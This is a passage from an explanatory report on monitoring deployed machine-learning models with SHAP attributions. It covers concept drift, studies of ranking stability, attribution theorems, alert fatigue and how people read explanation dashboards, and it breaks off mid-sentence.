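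TreeSHAP needs far less computation for decision trees. In its standard version, the number of steps grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the tree depth. With 500 trees of 64 leaves and a depth of six, that is about 1.2 million simple steps per applicant, and an ordinary computer can process all 3,000 applicants in about a minute. The explanation-shift classifier adds little computation. Mougan and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with four virtual processors and 32 gigabytes of memory.

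High-dimensional data need further shortcuts. Each speech recording in Decker and colleagues' experiment had 51,529 inputs, one for every point in a picture of the sound. The researchers grouped the points into 32 frequency bands and computed one attribution per band, which made the calculation feasible and the results easier to read.

Running the comparison more often need not add much SHAP computation. An attribution stays valid as long as the model and baseline stay the same, so the software can compute it once, when the application comes in, and reuse it in every later report. The overhead does grow, because a Model Monitor schedule starts a machine for each run, about 720 times a month if hourly and 30 if daily. Retraining adds more SHAP computation, because a new model needs new attributions for all the reference data as well.

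For a lender, noise will usually limit how often attributions can be checked before cost does. Three thousand applications a month is about four an hour, and the average attribution of four people is a very poor guide to the applicant pool. An hourly alarm would mostly react to chance differences in who applied. A weekly batch of about 700 gives much steadier averages for the whole pool, although it would include only about 35 self-employed applicants, who make up 5% of the total.

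## Failures that attribution charts do not show

Nigenda and colleagues recommend attribution monitoring as a possible early signal of falling accuracy that spares the owner the cost of collecting labels. It is reasonable to hope for such a signal when an income feed breaks, but not when concept drift occurs, because the attribution calculation uses no labels.

### Concept drift

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, notes that the SHAP values for a given case depend only on the model's input-output mapping and the input distributions. Pure concept drift changes only the correct answers, so the attributions and any ranking, average or classifier score computed from them stay the same.

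Suppose a model answers yes or no to whether a borrower will default, and is correct for 90 of 100 applicants. A year later, 100 applicants arrive with exactly the same recorded details, but the kinds of people who used to default now repay, and vice versa. The model gives the same 100 answers with exactly the same attributions, but is now correct for about 10 applicants.

Real drift is seldom this pure. When energy prices jump, some households stop applying for loans and others start. This change in applicants will move the chart a little, and an owner may wrongly conclude from the small movement that the problem is small.

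Attributions can reveal concept drift if new labels are used to retrain the model or to measure its errors. In an example from *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022), a logistic regression keeps learning from newly labelled cases. As the relation between inputs and labels changes, the model's decision boundary moves and its SHAP values change drastically. Mougan Navarro likewise notes that under concept drift, the SHAP values differ only after someone fits a second model to the new labels. The other method is to attribute the model's errors, as in the hospital example. In a simulation in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020), the responsible inputs stand out clearly when this is done. Neither method helps the bank in September, because it still lacks the labels.

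### Noisy inputs and stable rankings

*FMMO* (Framework for Model Monitoring and Observability), by Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), studies a case that should be easier for attributions, in which the inputs do change. Its main claim is that SHAP charts can stay stable while a model deteriorates, so owners should combine them with other monitors.

They used five datasets:

- COMPAS, with records of 7,214 criminal defendants
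- German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants
- Communities and Crime, with 2,215 US communities
- the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, with 16,789 records
- an artificial dataset with 25,000 cases

They trained two tree-based models, a random forest and XGBoost, on each dataset, then damaged the test data without retraining. In one test they added Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. For what they call uniform noise, they multiplied each value by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted it up or down by an amount chosen to hurt the model. They also used the expenditure survey without artificial noise, training on 2017–2019 and testing on 2020, when the pandemic had changed household spending.

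The artificial damage that Zafar and colleagues call covariate drift is closer to a measurement fault. Each case keeps its original label while its recorded inputs change. A 25-year-old whose recorded age is changed to 40 still behaves like a 25-year-old, so the relation between the recorded inputs and the correct answers changes too.

The researchers ranked the inputs by average absolute SHAP value before and after the damage, then compared the top three, five and ten. The first measure of agreement is the Jaccard similarity, the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either. If four of the top five remain, it is 4/6, or 67%. The second is the share of positions that hold the same input as before. This measure is severe, since agreement falls to zero if the top input drops to fifth and the other four each move up a place.

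They made the same comparison for a global surrogate, a single decision tree trained to imitate the model's predictions. The table converts some of their percentages into counts.

| Data and damage | Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | SHAP top five: kept / same place | Surrogate top five: kept / same place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenditure, Gaussian | Random forest | 0.870 | 0.870 | 5 / 5 | 2 / 1 |
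| Expenditure, year 2020 | XGBoost | 0.856 | 0.829 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 3 |
| COMPAS, uniform | Random forest | 0.708 | 0.707 | 5 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Artificial, Gaussian | Random forest | 0.947 | 0.846 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| Artificial, uniform | Random forest | 0.947 | 0.908 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Communities, uniform | XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.814 | 4 / 1 | 2 / 0 |

Zafar and colleagues give most space to the first row, where the inputs changed and the SHAP chart did not. But the model's performance did not change either, so an owner who relied on the chart would have missed nothing that needed repair. The fourth row is much better evidence for their claim, because the AUROC fell by ten points while the five most important inputs stayed in the same order.

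In other cases the SHAP rankings did change. On Communities and Crime with uniform noise, the AUROC fell by eight to nine points for both models, and only one of the top three inputs stayed in the top three. On the pandemic data, XGBoost lost 2.7 points and its ranking changed, while the random forest lost 1.4 points and its top five did not change. Whether the top five changes is therefore only weak evidence of whether a model is healthy.

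### False positives on COMPAS

The most worrying result concerns COMPAS, where the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend and a false positive is someone the model flags who does not. Zafar and colleagues injected drift into age and race. Under the stronger drift, the random forest's false positive rate rose from 37.84% to 70.39% for the protected group and from 10.17% to 36.17% for the privileged group, widening the gap from about 28 to 34 percentage points. Age was not among the top five SHAP inputs before or after the drift. Zafar and colleagues conclude that an auditor who relied on stable SHAP values would approve a model that had become discriminatory.

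The harm in this experiment is real, but a simpler chart would probably have revealed that something was wrong. Accuracy fell by only about four points in each group despite the many new false positives, so the model must also have flagged many more people who did reoffend. If half of the protected group did not reoffend, the share of that group the model flagged rose by about 28 percentage points. The output panel of an ordinary dashboard shows this rise without labels, although it cannot show which of the new flags are wrong.

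The attributions must have changed too, because with a fixed baseline the scores cannot change unless some attributions do. A chart of signed averages or a test for explanation shift could have detected this. The failure to show the change is therefore largely a limitation of the top-five list of absolute values. Even that list may have changed. Zafar and colleagues do not state which kind of noise produced the stronger drift, but if it was the uniform noise, two of the random forest's top five inputs changed places.

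Under the weaker drift, the false positive rate rose from 37.84% to 44.50% for the protected group and from 10.17% to 13.23% for the privileged group, while accuracy fell by less than one point. By the same calculation, the share of flagged people in the protected group rose by about six points. An owner could easily mistake that rise for ordinary variation, and could tell the difference only by checking outcomes for each group.

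### An alert in every condition

FMMO also estimates performance from the model's confidence and uses a classifier to try to distinguish live inputs from reference inputs. It recommends an audit if any of its monitors crosses a threshold, and it recommended one in all 22 experimental conditions.

That record is weak evidence of how useful the alerts are, because Zafar and colleagues tested 22 conditions with drift and none without. They acknowledge that their approach could increase false alarms and alert fatigue. The any-monitor rule makes more false alarms likely. If four independent monitors each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one fires is 19%. The alert on the expenditure data with Gaussian noise correctly detected a change in the inputs, but it was a false alarm for an owner who cares about accuracy.

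The surrogate tree's apparent sensitivity also needs a control. The researchers fitted one tree before the damage and a new one after it, whereas the SHAP values came from the same model both times. A small change in the data can alter a decision tree's first split and then everything below it, so some of the difference between the two trees may have nothing to do with drift. Fitting two trees to random halves of the undamaged data would have shown how much trees differ without drift. The table gives reason to suspect this problem, because the surrogate lost three of its top five inputs when the AUROC was unchanged and all five when it fell by four points, but only one when it fell by ten.

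Zafar and colleagues say SHAP is stable because it is a local method that perturbs the data around one case and fits a simple model there. This describes LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), another popular attribution method. SHAP compares the case with a baseline distribution that may lie far from it, a distinction that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues draw in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) also lists TreeSHAP among the methods that use such a baseline. *VARSHAP* (2025) argues that SHAP depends too much on global data and proposes a replacement.

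A more likely explanation is that the researchers' summary, like Amazon's ranking alarm, keeps little more than the ranking of the inputs. Noise can make individual predictions much worse without changing that ranking.

### Correlated inputs and random seeds

A chart can also mislead if its attributions describe the model poorly, often because the inputs are correlated. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional calculation by default, which can inflate the apparent importance of correlated inputs. The paper calls the choice between this and the observational calculation unsettled. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent, and recommend that anyone who publishes attributions state which calculation they used.

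Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no method of calculation can rank correlated inputs in a way that is faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it puts every input in order. When two inputs carry much the same information, training can produce equally good models that rely on them in opposite orders. A ranking that puts one input above the other must either change between these models or be wrong about one of them. To be both stable and faithful, it has to show the two inputs as tied, which makes it incomplete.

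Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio, which typically have a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. Over 20 retrainings on the same data with different random seeds, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

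The effect can be large in boosted trees, where training adds one tree at a time. When the first tree picks one of two correlated inputs, it uses most of the information they share, so the other input has little left to add. In an idealised model of this process, the ratio of their importance scores is $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, one input appears 2.8 times as important as the other, although the two are interchangeable.

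This matters when the bank releases a retrained model, because a change in the order of the top features may be due to the random seed. It does not affect the monthly chart of a model that stays fixed. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1%. The average is stable, but it describes a family of possible models rather than the one in use, for which the owner is responsible.

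Data preparation can change attributions even without retraining. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouped one continuous input, age, into bins and kept the classifier fixed. In all six conditions, age's SHAP value changed more than it varied between repeated runs on unchanged data, with median ratios from 2.4 to 59. In 45% to 94% of cases, the attribution changed by a large amount but the predicted class did not change. The top three inputs stayed the same. An alarm on the size of attributions might well have fired after this harmless edit, but one based on their ranking, such as NDCG, would not have.

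### Disagreement between methods and between models

Attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction, so an owner may not be able to check one against another. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem.

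*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on the same credit-risk model and 100 test cases. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but the rank correlation across those eight was only 0.43 (Kendall's tau) and not statistically significant. LIME's top input, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A bank reporting the model's ten main factors would therefore give a similar list with either method, but would name a different factor as the most important.

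Disagreement between two explanation methods can be a useful warning. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations side by side, links disagreement to regions where inputs interact, the data are sparse or the model's output changes abruptly. An analyst should be slow to trust any single explanation of a case from such a region. The disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and possibly neither is, because they measure different things.

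Explanations can also differ between models that make the same predictions. Thackshanaramana compared SHAP explanations from pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no predictions, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. The rank correlation between the explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. Explanations were much more similar when both models were of the same type than when one was tree-based and the other linear.

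Two models can make the same decisions but have different attribution charts, because SHAP explains a model's scores rather than its decisions. Both may predict default for an applicant, for example, with scores of 0.55 and 0.95. A linear model also cannot represent interactions, so its attribution to income is the same whatever the applicant's debt, whereas a tree model's may depend on the debt. If a bank replaces a logistic regression with boosted trees, it should expect the attribution chart to change even if every loan decision stays the same.

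### What an attribution cannot reveal about small changes

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a positive attribution from SHAP or similar methods does not reliably indicate that reducing the feature would lower the score. If debt adds 0.10 to an applicant's score, people often read this as advice to pay off some debt, but doing so may not lower the score.

Two models can give an applicant's debt the same attribution even when the applicant needs opposite advice under each. Suppose the bank scores applicants on debt alone, the average score is 0.20, and one applicant scores 0.30. SHAP values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so debt's attribution is 0.10 whatever the shape of the model. In one such model, the score rises with debt around this applicant's level, so paying off a little debt would lower it. In another, the score falls with debt around that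 level, so paying off a little would raise it, and the average is still 0.20 because the model behaves differently at other debt levels.

The theorem generalises this to many inputs. It covers attribution methods with two properties. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, then each input receives the attribution it would have received on its own. Suppose someone uses a rule based only on an input's attribution to decide which of two behaviours the model has near a case, such as a rising or a falling score. Then

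$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects a falling score, and specificity is the chance that it raises no alarm when the score rises, each calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. A rule with 80% sensitivity has at most 20% specificity. Someone who ignored the attribution and guessed "falling" at random 80% of the time would do at least as well.

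The theorem requires that the input can vary around the case, with some of the baseline data lying outside the neighbourhood in question. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Linear models do not, and attributions give the right answer for them. The theorem as stated doesn't strictly cover boosted trees, because they produce step functions, but the debt example still applies to them because it relies only on completeness.

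A worst-case theorem does not establish how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They used attributions to infer whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

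The remedy is to query the model directly. The bank can find out what paying off some debt would do to a score by lowering the debt in the record and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the model's slope has a known limit, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change across ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Those runs take two seconds at 10,000 predictions a second.

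Despite the theorem, a shift in the distribution of attributions during monitoring still means that the inputs have changed, provided the model and the baseline stay fixed. But a near-zero bar for age does not establish that the model ignores age. To find out, an auditor has to vary the age and check whether the output changes.

### Tests of faithfulness

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced "sanity checks" to test whether saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter to an image classifier, reflect what the model computes. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, and in a second check trained a network on shuffled labels. If a map looks the same afterwards, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) note in *Delta-Audit* that some maps ignored the model or the data. The checks can identify useless methods, but a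 method that passes them may still be inaccurate.

Newer tests mostly involve changing inputs and measuring the effect on the prediction. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses one such test, with a score from −1 to 1 that is high when the inputs with the largest attributions also have the largest effect on the prediction. The tester has to choose replacement values for the inputs, so the difficulty of choosing a baseline also affects the test.

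In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) applied this idea to a model in changing conditions. The model was an isolation forest, which scored card transactions by how easily random splits separated them from the rest. Ozechi trained it on the earliest 60% of the data and divided the remainder into four consecutive periods of 59,054 transactions each. More than half of the 376 inputs drifted in every period, but two tests showed no significant concept drift. Ozechi explained the model's scores with ExIFFI, an attribution method designed for isolation forests.

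To measure faithfulness, Ozechi replaced the five most important inputs of each transaction with typical values and recorded how much the fraud score changed. The average change fell from 3.49% in the first period to 3.17% in the last, a relative decline of 9.1%. Over the same time, the importance rankings of neighbouring periods had correlations between 0.81 and 0.83. Ozechi concludes that a stable ranking does not guarantee a faithful explanation, and that owners should monitor faithfulness separately.

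The conclusion is sensible, but this decline only weakly supports it. The top five inputs' share of total importance also fell, from 18% to 17%, so replacing them should have had a smaller effect even if the explanations were as accurate as before. The model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of fraud caught, fell much further, from 0.27 to 0.20. As Ozechi acknowledges, the study covers one dataset, one type of model and one attribution method.

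In the same study, Ozechi also used the old model's explanations to choose which inputs to replace in a retrained model. Replacing these inputs had 72% to 77% of the effect of replacing inputs chosen with fresh explanations, but about 14 times the effect of replacing random inputs. A bank that retrains its model should therefore recompute the stored explanations before anyone uses them to justify the new model's decisions.

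SHAP can also get the direction of an effect wrong even when it is right about the size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested this on 116 internal features of a language model by intervening on them and comparing the measured effects with SHAP's attributions. SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effects, but the correlation for direction was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. A loan model with eleven inputs is very different from a language model, but the result is a reason to test the signs on a chart separately from the lengths of the bars.

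### Attributions as one signal among several

Defenders of attribution monitoring can accept most of these results and reply that a monitoring signal can be useful without being sufficient. Ayoub, Natalino and colleagues (2026) test this claim in *Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks*. Their model predicts whether a proposed path through a fibre-optic network will carry a signal of acceptable quality. The serious mistake is to approve a bad path.

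The system first flags the predictions about which the model is least certain, then checks the four largest SHAP values of each. Their sum must point in the same direction as the decision, and at least one of the four must belong to a known physical cause, such as path length, and have a plausible sign. For example, a very long path must not count in favour of approval. If either check fails, the system defers the decision to a person or a cautious fallback.

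On the second of two datasets, with 5% of predictions flagged, the SHAP checks reduced the rate of wrongly approved bad paths by 81% and the share of automated decisions by 1.8%. Deferring every flagged prediction reduced wrong approvals by 79%, but it reduced automated decisions by 5.1%. Ayoub and colleagues regard the method as a proof of concept that complements measures of uncertainty.

The system does save manual work, but the SHAP checks may not be the reason. They apply only to predictions that the uncertainty filter has already flagged, so they cannot catch an error that the filter misses. Their error rate is slightly better because the filter also defers correct rejections, which shrinks the group used to calculate the rate. The checks also did not reduce wrongful rejections of good paths, which suggests that nearly all the deferred decisions were approvals. A system that deferred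 every uncertain approval without computing SHAP values might have done as well, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

Hemmat and Fatemi propose using attributions to compare two versions of a model on the same cases, which avoids some of these problems. They subtracted the old version's attributions from the new version's in 45 comparisons, covering five types of model and three small datasets. They calculated each attribution by replacing one input with a typical value and measuring the effect on the output. When they changed the mathematical form of a classifier for breast cancer data, the size of the attribution change correlated at 0.998 with the size of the output change across cases. When they changed only the search procedure of a nearest-neighbour model, which should make no difference, the ten most important inputs stayed the same.

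An owner can see a change in outputs without attributions, but attributions help identify which inputs to examine. Before releasing a retrained loan model, the bank could run the old and new versions on last month's 3,000 applications and list the inputs whose attributions changed most. It should first retrain the old version a few times with different random seeds and compare those copies in the same way. If income and the debt ratio swap places in the attribution ranking among those copies, the same swap in the new version is no reason to delay the release.

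## How people read explanation dashboards and respond to alerts

An attribution chart can improve a deployed model only if someone reads it correctly and can act on it. Interviews and experiments suggest that people often misread these charts or lack the authority to act on them, even when the attributions are sound.

### From an alert to a decision

Suppose the bank's monitoring software reports in June that the attributions for income have shifted. An analyst on the owner's team confirms that the alert isn't a fluke, rules out a broken feed and traces the shift to the campaign aimed at graduates. Somebody then has to decide whether to leave the model alone, retrain it, or pause it and let loan officers work without scores.

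The analyst can run the checks alone but probably can't pause the model. A pause would slow lending, so it needs approval from whoever is responsible for the lending results. If the bank hasn't agreed in advance who that is and what would justify a pause, the response will probably stall at this step while the model keeps scoring applicants.

*Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a real chain of this kind. The model uses about 1,400 inputs, such as temperatures and vibration readings, to predict whether a turbine's brake pad will fail, so its alerts concern the turbines rather than the model. A monitoring and analysis team sees the prediction first and writes a summary, for example that turbine 50's brake pad is likely to fail because the brake caliper is running hotter. The operations team reads the summary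 and decides what to do. If the risk is serious, the operations team tells the team at the wind farm, which inspects the turbine and may hire a contractor to repair it.

The people who know the model never see the brake pad, and the model's explanation may never reach whoever inspects the pad. Zytek and colleagues call the analysis team a "bridge" because it understands both machine learning and turbines. They recommend designing displays with such people, since engineers are busy with their own jobs and have little time to test charts.

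### Disagreement over who monitors

Many organisations haven't settled who should receive an alert about the model itself. For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), Decker, Gross and colleagues interviewed 36 people from Siemens, startups, technical associations and research institutes. Some wanted automation engineers, service technicians or operators to monitor models, which would require training and well-designed dashboards. Others thought only data scientists could do it, and still others thought the work was too broad for one person and needed a team.

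The interviewees also disagreed about what to monitor. Some would watch the model and some the data. Others would, for certain uses, watch only a business measure such as a factory's throughput, and examine the model if that measure fell. This is sensible in a factory that measures its throughput every hour, but a bank that waited for its loan losses to rise would find out about a failing model a year or two late.

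There was more agreement about what an alert should contain. According to industrial interviews by Decker and colleagues, monitoring staff need to know the type of problem, its cause, its urgency, what to do, and what might happen if they do nothing. An attribution chart gives only a clue about the cause, so someone has to write the other parts of the alert in advance.

Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, interviewed 13 practitioners from fields including finance, healthcare and online retail. They wanted monitoring software to suggest actions but not trigger them, and in particular not to retrain a model automatically. They also wanted to find the groups of cases in which a model misbehaves, and to see model metrics next to business metrics. Several raised what the researchers call the "so what" problem, meaning that a chart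 may be correct without helping anyone improve a business result.

Two of the three researchers worked at Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, and they recruited people who build such tools or need them. The sample therefore probably overstates general demand for monitoring. It is better evidence of what frustrates people who already monitor models.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many alerts needing no action that they begin to ignore all of them. One practitioner interviewed by Shergadwala and colleagues said they would be angry if somebody woke them at midnight about drift that did not exist. Another had worked on an app whose use peaked every weekend. A monitor that compares Saturday with the days before it would report drift every week, and the developers would soon stop looking at the alerts. These examples come from interviews, and one interviewee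 doubted that the field has good measures of alert fatigue.

Suppose the bank tests each of its model's eleven inputs once a week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. Even if nothing changes all year, it can expect about 29 false alerts (11 × 52 × 0.05). If two real problems also occur and the monitor catches both, only about one alert in fifteen points to a real problem.

The bank could send an alert only when the same input fails the test two weeks in a row. If the weeks are independent, this cuts the expected number of false alerts to between one and two a year, but alerts about real problems arrive at least a week later. Seasonal patterns need a different fix, such as comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays. Shergadwala and colleagues suggest letting the people who receive alerts adjust the thresholds themselves, because they know which changes are normal in their field.

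Another approach is to remove unreliable warning signs from the model. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a field study of cable work at offshore wind farms, kept only the relationships between working conditions and trouble that held across cables. This halved the false alarms from a model that warns operators up to three minutes ahead, and the researchers estimate it would cut non-productive time by 11%. One relationship they dropped was the link operators believed existed between small increases in speed and trouble. However, the researchers note that operators compensate for risks they notice, which can keep a real danger from showing up in the logs. The operators may therefore have been right about speed even though the data didn't support them.

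### What data scientists notice in a chart

Once analysts open the dashboard, they may still explain away a plainly visible fault. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income from US census data, together with charts of what drove its predictions. The researchers had built six common problems into the task and asked a question about each.

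| Problem | Data scientists who noticed |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the average age of 38 replaced the true age | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two inputs both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were sorted into arbitrary bins | 3 of 11 |
| The model was trained on data from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

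The last two problems were the easiest to notice because the questions pointed almost directly at them. The other four were faults in the data that participants had to spot in the charts. They did so in only 11 of 44 opportunities, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

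The false ages made the predicted income jump at 38. One participant saw the jump and admitted not knowing the reason, but decided it made sense because the explanation clearly showed it. The bank's analyst could make the same mistake with a broken income feed, since the analyst can always think of a plausible story about graduates.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with scrambled labels, which made the least important inputs look like the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but did not rate it significantly less ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness above neutral. More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the scrambled charts.

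None of the study's participants owned the model or would have suffered if it failed, and a bank's risk team knows its own data much better than they knew theirs. Still, the study suggests an easy way for model owners to test their own staff, by planting a fault in a copy of the dashboard and seeing who finds it.

Participants who had charts of a generalised additive model read them more accurately and with less mental effort than participants who had SHAP charts of a more complex model. A generalised additive model's prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, so a chart of a curve shows exactly what the model does with that input.

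### Asking questions instead of searching a dashboard

Some reading errors come from the dashboard layout. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets people type questions about a model in ordinary English. A language model translates each question into a formal query, and the software runs the query and puts the result into a prewritten sentence.

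They compared it with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source dashboard. The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all without experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant used each tool to answer five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
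| Health workers: answers correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Health workers: correct, out of all questions | 49% | 79% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: answers correct | 62.5% | 100% |
| Machine-learning group: correct, out of all questions | 46% | 94% |

The median time per question also fell, from 159 seconds to 76. Among the health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future. Only seven of the 13 machine-learning participants agreed, although the group had correctly answered every question it completed with the tool. One preferred to draw conclusions from the data without help.

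Much of the advantage came from easier navigation. Participants using the dashboard made nearly half of their mistakes on two questions about the most important inputs for a single prediction. To answer these questions, they had to open the right tab, select the right case and sort the inputs. Opening the dashboard on the relevant case when somebody clicks an alert might prevent many of these errors.

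The test also measured only whether people could find facts about the model. Someone could correctly report the jump at age 38 and score full marks without suspecting a fault. A conversational tool can also misunderstand a question and give a correct answer to a different one. On a separate set of test questions about the diabetes data, the best translator that Slack and colleagues tried produced exactly the intended query 77% of the time. Current language models would probably do better, but the reply should still state which group of cases it covers, as TalkToModel's replies do.

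### Displays for screeners and engineers

People who decide individual cases need different charts than the model's owner does. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 child-welfare screeners in Colorado, who decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse. A model with 461 inputs scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. A team of screeners spends five to ten minutes on each case.

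In a trial that showed only the score, the teams tended to ignore it when it contradicted their judgement, and one team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. The researchers then designed several explanation pages, and 13 screeners tried most of them on realistic cases. The screeners found the page of SHAP values for the current case helpful in 91.8% of their case analyses. They never listed the page showing the overall importance of the inputs as helpful, although an owner would start with that kind of chart.

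The screeners' comments changed the display in several ways:

- It now shows ten inputs by default, where it used to show more than 400.
- It refers to "risk factors" and "protective factors", because a "positive" contribution to a risk score is bad news.
- It merges overlapping inputs, such as the child's age in years and a set of yes-or-no age groups.
- It replaces "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings".

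*Pyreal* (2023) turned this kind of rewording into a software library, which the researchers later used for the wind turbines too.

One screener noticed that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a child's risk score, and couldn't see why that would be protective. This observation is valuable because the model may have learned something about record-keeping rather than about danger to children. But Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that screeners tried to correct the model's reasoning. They disregarded scores they doubted, so the model's owner would not have learned of the problem without asking.

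The study can't show whether the display led to better decisions, because the researchers used synthetic input data and didn't measure decision quality. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting a score was that it agreed with their intuition. If screeners use scores only when they agree with their intuition, the scores can't correct their mistakes.

The turbine project shows that what makes a display good depends on its users. The child-welfare screeners rejected a page of similar past cases because they feared it would bias their decisions about families. The turbine team asked for such a page, and comparing brake pads doesn't raise that concern. The project also added a page that compares a turbine's readings, predictions and attributions at different times, so engineers can see what changed between a normal prediction and a warning.

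Zytek and colleagues planned to test whether the display helps by running it for one to three months and comparing the results with similar past periods. Only about one brake pad fails each month across all the turbines, so counting prevented failures was impractical. They favoured measuring the share of alerts that the operations team investigates further. That share is easy to track, but a persuasive display would raise it even if the extra inspections found nothing. The share of inspections that find a worn brake pad would be a useful check.

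### Explanations and over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when the advice is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes it from trust, which is a willingness to rely on the system. A person may also follow bad advice by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision.

People who know little about a subject seem most at risk of relying too heavily on a model. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier work to this effect, and the *Sibyl* study suggests the same. Twelve data and social scientists without screening experience reported relying on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One of the scientists used the score to justify closing a case without exploring the factors behind it.

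Earlier results are mixed on whether explanations help users spot bad advice, as designers often hope they will. According to *AI Knows Best?*, one study found that causal explanations helped people recognise when a system was unreliable, while others found that complicated explanations misled users.

Recent experiments give little support to the hope that explanations help users reject wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice with and without plain-language explanations. Participants followed correct advice in 74.6% of cases with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since the benefit came entirely from correct advice, it would shrink as a model got worse, which is when the owner most needs users to object.

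*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared types of explanation among about 200 people judging claims. The researchers expected explanations of the system's uncertainty to work best, but over-reliance did not differ significantly between the types. Participants reported using the explanations more often when the system was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%). Some said the explanations helped them spot errors, so a few readers may benefit even if the average reader doesn't.

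Adding SHAP values to the loan officer's screen is therefore not a dependable way for the bank to guard against wrong scores. If officers accept more scores afterwards, the owner shouldn't count that as evidence that the model works. The bank could instead make officers consider the evidence for themselves, for example by having them record a provisional decision before they see the score. The bank would then also know how often the score changes a decision.

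### Explanations that no longer match the prediction

A reader who interprets a chart correctly can also be misled if the chart is out of date, which happens when software reuses an old explanation to save computing time. Suppose a data centre's monitoring model raises its estimated chance of a fault from 0.20 to 0.80 because a processor is heating up. The explanation attributes most of this 0.60 increase to the processor's temperature. A minute later the processor is cooling and the estimate has fallen to 0.70, but the screen still shows the old explanation, so an engineer would conclude that the processor is still getting hotter.

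Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, address this by deciding at each reading whether to compute a new explanation. Let $s_t$ be the current score, $\mu_{t-1}$ a running average of earlier scores, and $\hat\sigma_{t-1}$ a running average of how far scores have recently strayed from it. The software computes a new explanation when

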